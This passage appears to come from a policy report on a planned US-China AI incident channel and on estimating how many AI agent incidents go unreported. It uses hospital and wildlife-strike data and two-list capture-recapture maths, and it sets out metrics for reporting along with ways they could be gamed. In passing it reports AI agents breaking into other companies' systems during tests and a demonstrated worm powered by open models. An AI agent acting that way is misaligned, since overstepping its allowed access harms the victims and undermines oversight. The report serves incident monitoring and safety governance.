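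The channel could also keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is more urgent than teaching developers about faults. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing might think that Washington was behind it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as writing that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A quick call could help, especially if the American government could supply logs showing what the developer had asked the agent to do.

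First, the US government would have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both countries need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. The United States has no general federal requirement to report such incidents. Lee and Hedlin write that several agencies share oversight in China, and that many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

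Experts also disagree about the likely threshold. Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, which would include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's narrower threshold would produce fewer calls, but officials might not hear about an agent that had entered a hospital's network without yet damaging it.

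玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the Chinese and US governments need to settle how quickly to notify each other and what happens if one fails to. Neither government is likely to accept a penalty from the other. Demanding an explanation at the next meeting might be more realistic.

By November the plan had advanced mostly in speeches. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent also said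 the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

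A communication channel can be in working order and still fail because the other side won't answer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and tested it every hour. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the US and Chinese defence chiefs, and China declined. An AI incident channel would also need regular tests, as well as staff on both sides who were allowed to reply before their leaders had agreed on what to say.

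## Measuring how many incidents go unreported

If a channel receives ten reports in its first year and thirty in its second, AI agents may have become more dangerous, developers may have become better at noticing and reporting incidents, or companies may have run more agents. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the US health department's inspector general, ten of 34 administrators interviewed said their reporting data could be similarly hard to interpret, for example because a rise might reflect either more harm or better reporting.

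Counting severe events separately helps because they are usually harder to overlook. In the United States, reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013, but reports of strikes that damaged the aircraft fell from a peak of 764 in 2000 to 605 in 2013 (AIN, 2015). Better reporting of harmless strikes probably explains much of the overall rise, although airports may also have become better at keeping large birds away.

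We learn even less from a channel that receives no reports. Suppose ten incidents happen in a year and each has a 5% chance of reaching the recipient. The chance that the recipient hears of none is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each incident has a 20% chance of reaching the recipient, the chance of hearing of none is still about 11%. Services Australia had no report of the Medicare breach for 83 days, during which its records would have looked the same as if nothing had happened.

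### What hospitals and airlines miss

To measure unreported incidents, someone has to find incidents without relying on reports. The inspector general's study did this by reviewing the medical records of a random sample of 780 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and physicians then read the 420 cases they flagged. The review found 302 harmful events. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether each event was in an incident reporting system and received answers about 293. Staff had reported 40 of these, or 14%.

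All the hospitals that answered had a reporting system, but staff had used it for only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which caused permanent disability or death. They reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall is sudden and easy to recognise, while an infection develops slowly and can look like an ordinary complication. Administrators thought staff had not considered most of the unreported events reportable. AI developers may have the same problem with an agent that gradually collects permissions it should not have.

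The true share may be somewhat above 14%, because hospitals answered two years later and some may have lost reports or been reluctant to hand them over. But the study probably missed some events, since physicians could not find harm that nobody had written down, and counting those events would lower the share.

A later study of patients discharged in October 2018 found that hospitals captured 94 of 266 harmful events, or 35%. They missed 49%, and the status of the other 16% was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the later study also counted events that hospitals caught through record reviews and patient monitoring.

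Hospitals also failed to pass on events they knew about. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, but hospitals reported only 5. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths. In some cases staff had misread the rules. One hospital thought a patient had arrived with an infection that had developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events is a small sample, but hospitals did worse in the earlier study, reporting 3 events when the rules required 35.

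Aviation seems to do much better with wildlife strikes. According to Wei and Heim, Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife expert who studied the question for the FAA, estimated that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft reached its reporting systems. Avionics Today (2015) gives a much lower figure from Dolbeer's work, 47% of wildlife strikes between 2009 and 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. The two figures may cover different groups of aircraft or airports. The 91% should therefore be cited only for wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft, not as the share of all safety problems that airlines report.

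The figure may be high partly because the FAA receives strike reports from many sources. One system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that someone else had also reported. Reporting was mostly voluntary, and Dolbeer concluded that the FAA had enough reports to track national trends without making reporting compulsory.

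An inspector could adapt the hospital method to agents' logs, but a purely random sample would seldom work. Anthropic's July 2026 review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one. The inspector would need to screen the logs first, as the nurses did with patients' records, and then read the suspicious runs closely. Reading some of the runs that passed the screen would also help show what it misses.

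### Incidents that people notice before monitors do

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. As noted earlier, it found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services. In other cloud services the figure was 13.7%. Many of the AI services were new, and their monitors were often adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services.

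This is good evidence that a developer should not rely on automated monitoring alone, but it does not mean that 38.3% of incidents go unreported. The study covered only incidents in Microsoft's records, so we cannot use it to estimate how many were never recorded. "People" includes both Microsoft's own engineers and customers, so 38.3% is not the share found by outsiders. Most of the serious incidents studied in depth involved poor performance or failed deployments, which are quite different from an agent breaking into another company.

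The records also list each incident as detected by either a person or a monitor. If they had shown which incidents both detected independently, the researchers could have estimated how many both missed.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake from the overlap between two catches. They mark and release the fish from the first catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in the second. The same method can estimate how many AI incidents go unreported.

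Suppose that in one year developers report 20 incidents and outsiders, such as victims and security researchers, find 15. Six incidents are on both lists. Developers therefore reported 6 of the 15 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If developers also reported 40% of all incidents, their 20 reports are 40% of the total, which must be

20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different incidents, so an estimated 21 are on neither.

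| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders did not find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers reported it | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Developers did not report it | 9 | 21 (estimated) | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- Every entry is a real incident, and whoever compares the lists can tell when two entries describe the same one.
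- Finding an incident on one list does not make it more or less likely to be on the other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because a highly visible break-in is likely to appear on both lists, while a quiet one may appear on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

For example, suppose the same 20 reports and 15 discoveries are a mixture of conspicuous and quiet incidents:

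| | Developers reported | Outsiders found | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Quiet | 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Both kinds, estimated separately and added | 20 | 15 | 6 | 70 |

The estimate rises from 50 to 70, and the number on neither list from 21 to 41. Nearly all of the extra incidents are quiet. Splitting the lists helps but leaves very few incidents in each group. If one more quiet incident had been on both lists, the estimate for quiet incidents would have dropped from 50 to 25.

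The estimate also comes out too low if one side tells the other about an incident. Once a victim has called a developer, the developer can hardly leave the incident off its list, so an analyst should count it as the developer's only if the developer had already found it. The estimate comes out too high if the lists describe the same break-in so differently that nobody matches the entries. With four matches instead of six, the estimated total would be 75.

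The method cannot count incidents that have no chance of appearing on either list, for example because nobody kept the logs. Outsiders also have almost no chance of noticing an agent that misbehaves entirely inside its developer's test environment. The estimate is therefore most useful for incidents that reached somebody else's systems, and even there a range such as "probably at least 50" would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number.

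### Five measures for a channel

A recipient could publish a few simple measures each year. Developers and recipients can manipulate all of them, so each needs a check.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How someone could game it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that outsiders found first | Weak monitoring by developers | Report many trivial incidents found in-house | Count serious incidents separately |
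| Days from detection to report | Managers or lawyers delaying reports | Record a later detection date | Compare it with alerts and staff messages |
| Near misses reported per incident | Staff reporting only what they cannot hide | File blocked attempts in bulk, or relabel incidents as near misses | Read a random sample of reports |
| Share of corrective actions finished on time | Faults that stay open | Choose easy actions and distant due dates | Have an auditor approve the dates and test the repairs |
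| Repeats of a known failure at another developer | Warnings that do not arrive or that nobody acts on | Describe the same failure in different words | Let the learning body decide what counts as a repeat |

The first measure is particularly easy for a developer to lower without improving its monitoring. If outsiders found six of a developer's ten incidents, the share is 60%. If the developer then reports another 40 minor incidents that its own staff found, the share falls to 12%. A developer could also lower the share by making it harder for outsiders to look, so a recipient should note how many people outside the company have access to its systems.

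To measure delays, the recipient first has to define the dates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template asks when an incident began, ended and was detected, but does not formally define these dates. The detection date could be when the first automated alert was issued, when an engineer first read it, or when a manager accepted that there was an incident. The time of the first alert is the hardest to dispute, if the developer has kept the alert.

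Nobody yet knows what a normal ratio of near misses to incidents would be for AI agents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, so a recipient of reports could compare a developer's ratio with its own past ratios but not with a reliable industry average. A sudden fall in the ratio would be worth asking the developer about, because it might mean that the safeguards had improved or that a busy team had stopped reporting near misses.

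Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. A recipient needs to settle this before it counts repeats. It should also count a repeat only if the second developer had time to act on the warning, since Birch, in the earlier invented example, could not have fixed a fault it had not heard of. A year without recorded repeats could still mean only that the second developer did not report them.

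Several measures are harder to manipulate together than one alone. A developer that records a later detection date than the true one will seem to report incidents faster but detect them more slowly, and outsiders may appear to have found some of them first. A recipient should therefore publish the measures together, along with its estimate of the number of unreported incidents and how it made that estimate.

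### Agents that frontier developers cannot see

These measures cover only the organisations that are supposed to report. New York's RAISE Act requires companies that train very large models to report incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that this rule misses a growing part of the problem, because the computing power used to train a model does not determine what an agent built on it can do. An agent built on a smaller model may have access to a company's email, bank account and servers.

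Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap in reporting. Their developers normally have no logs from other people's computers, so they cannot report what happens there. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. If a criminal released a similar worm, a reporting system limited to frontier developers might receive no reports of it.

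According to Matias and Zhang, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Most of that half could browse the web, control a computer or take similar actions.

Matias and Zhang propose that reporting rules account for an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, and cover the whole chain of companies that supply and run it. The main objection is cost. A frontier developer can afford a reporting team, but a small shop that uses an agent to answer customers probably cannot, and it may not recognise an incident. Frontier developers also run the most capable agents, so it makes sense for a new regulator to start with them.

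A wider system could give different groups different duties. Wei and Heim describe a network for pesticides in which farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres contribute information about harm. An equivalent for AI could require cloud companies and businesses that run powerful agents to report serious incidents, and give everyone else a simple form or a phone number. Matias and Zhang similarly recommend making reports easier to file.

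Reports from this wider group would also improve the two-list estimate. Suppose 5 of the 15 incidents that outsiders found came from open-weight models running on other people's computers, so the developers could not have reported them. If those 5 are excluded, developers reported 6 of the remaining 10, which is 60% instead of 40%, and the estimated total for incidents they could have seen falls from 50 to about 33. Making this correction requires finding out whose agent caused each incident, which Hugging Face could not do alone.
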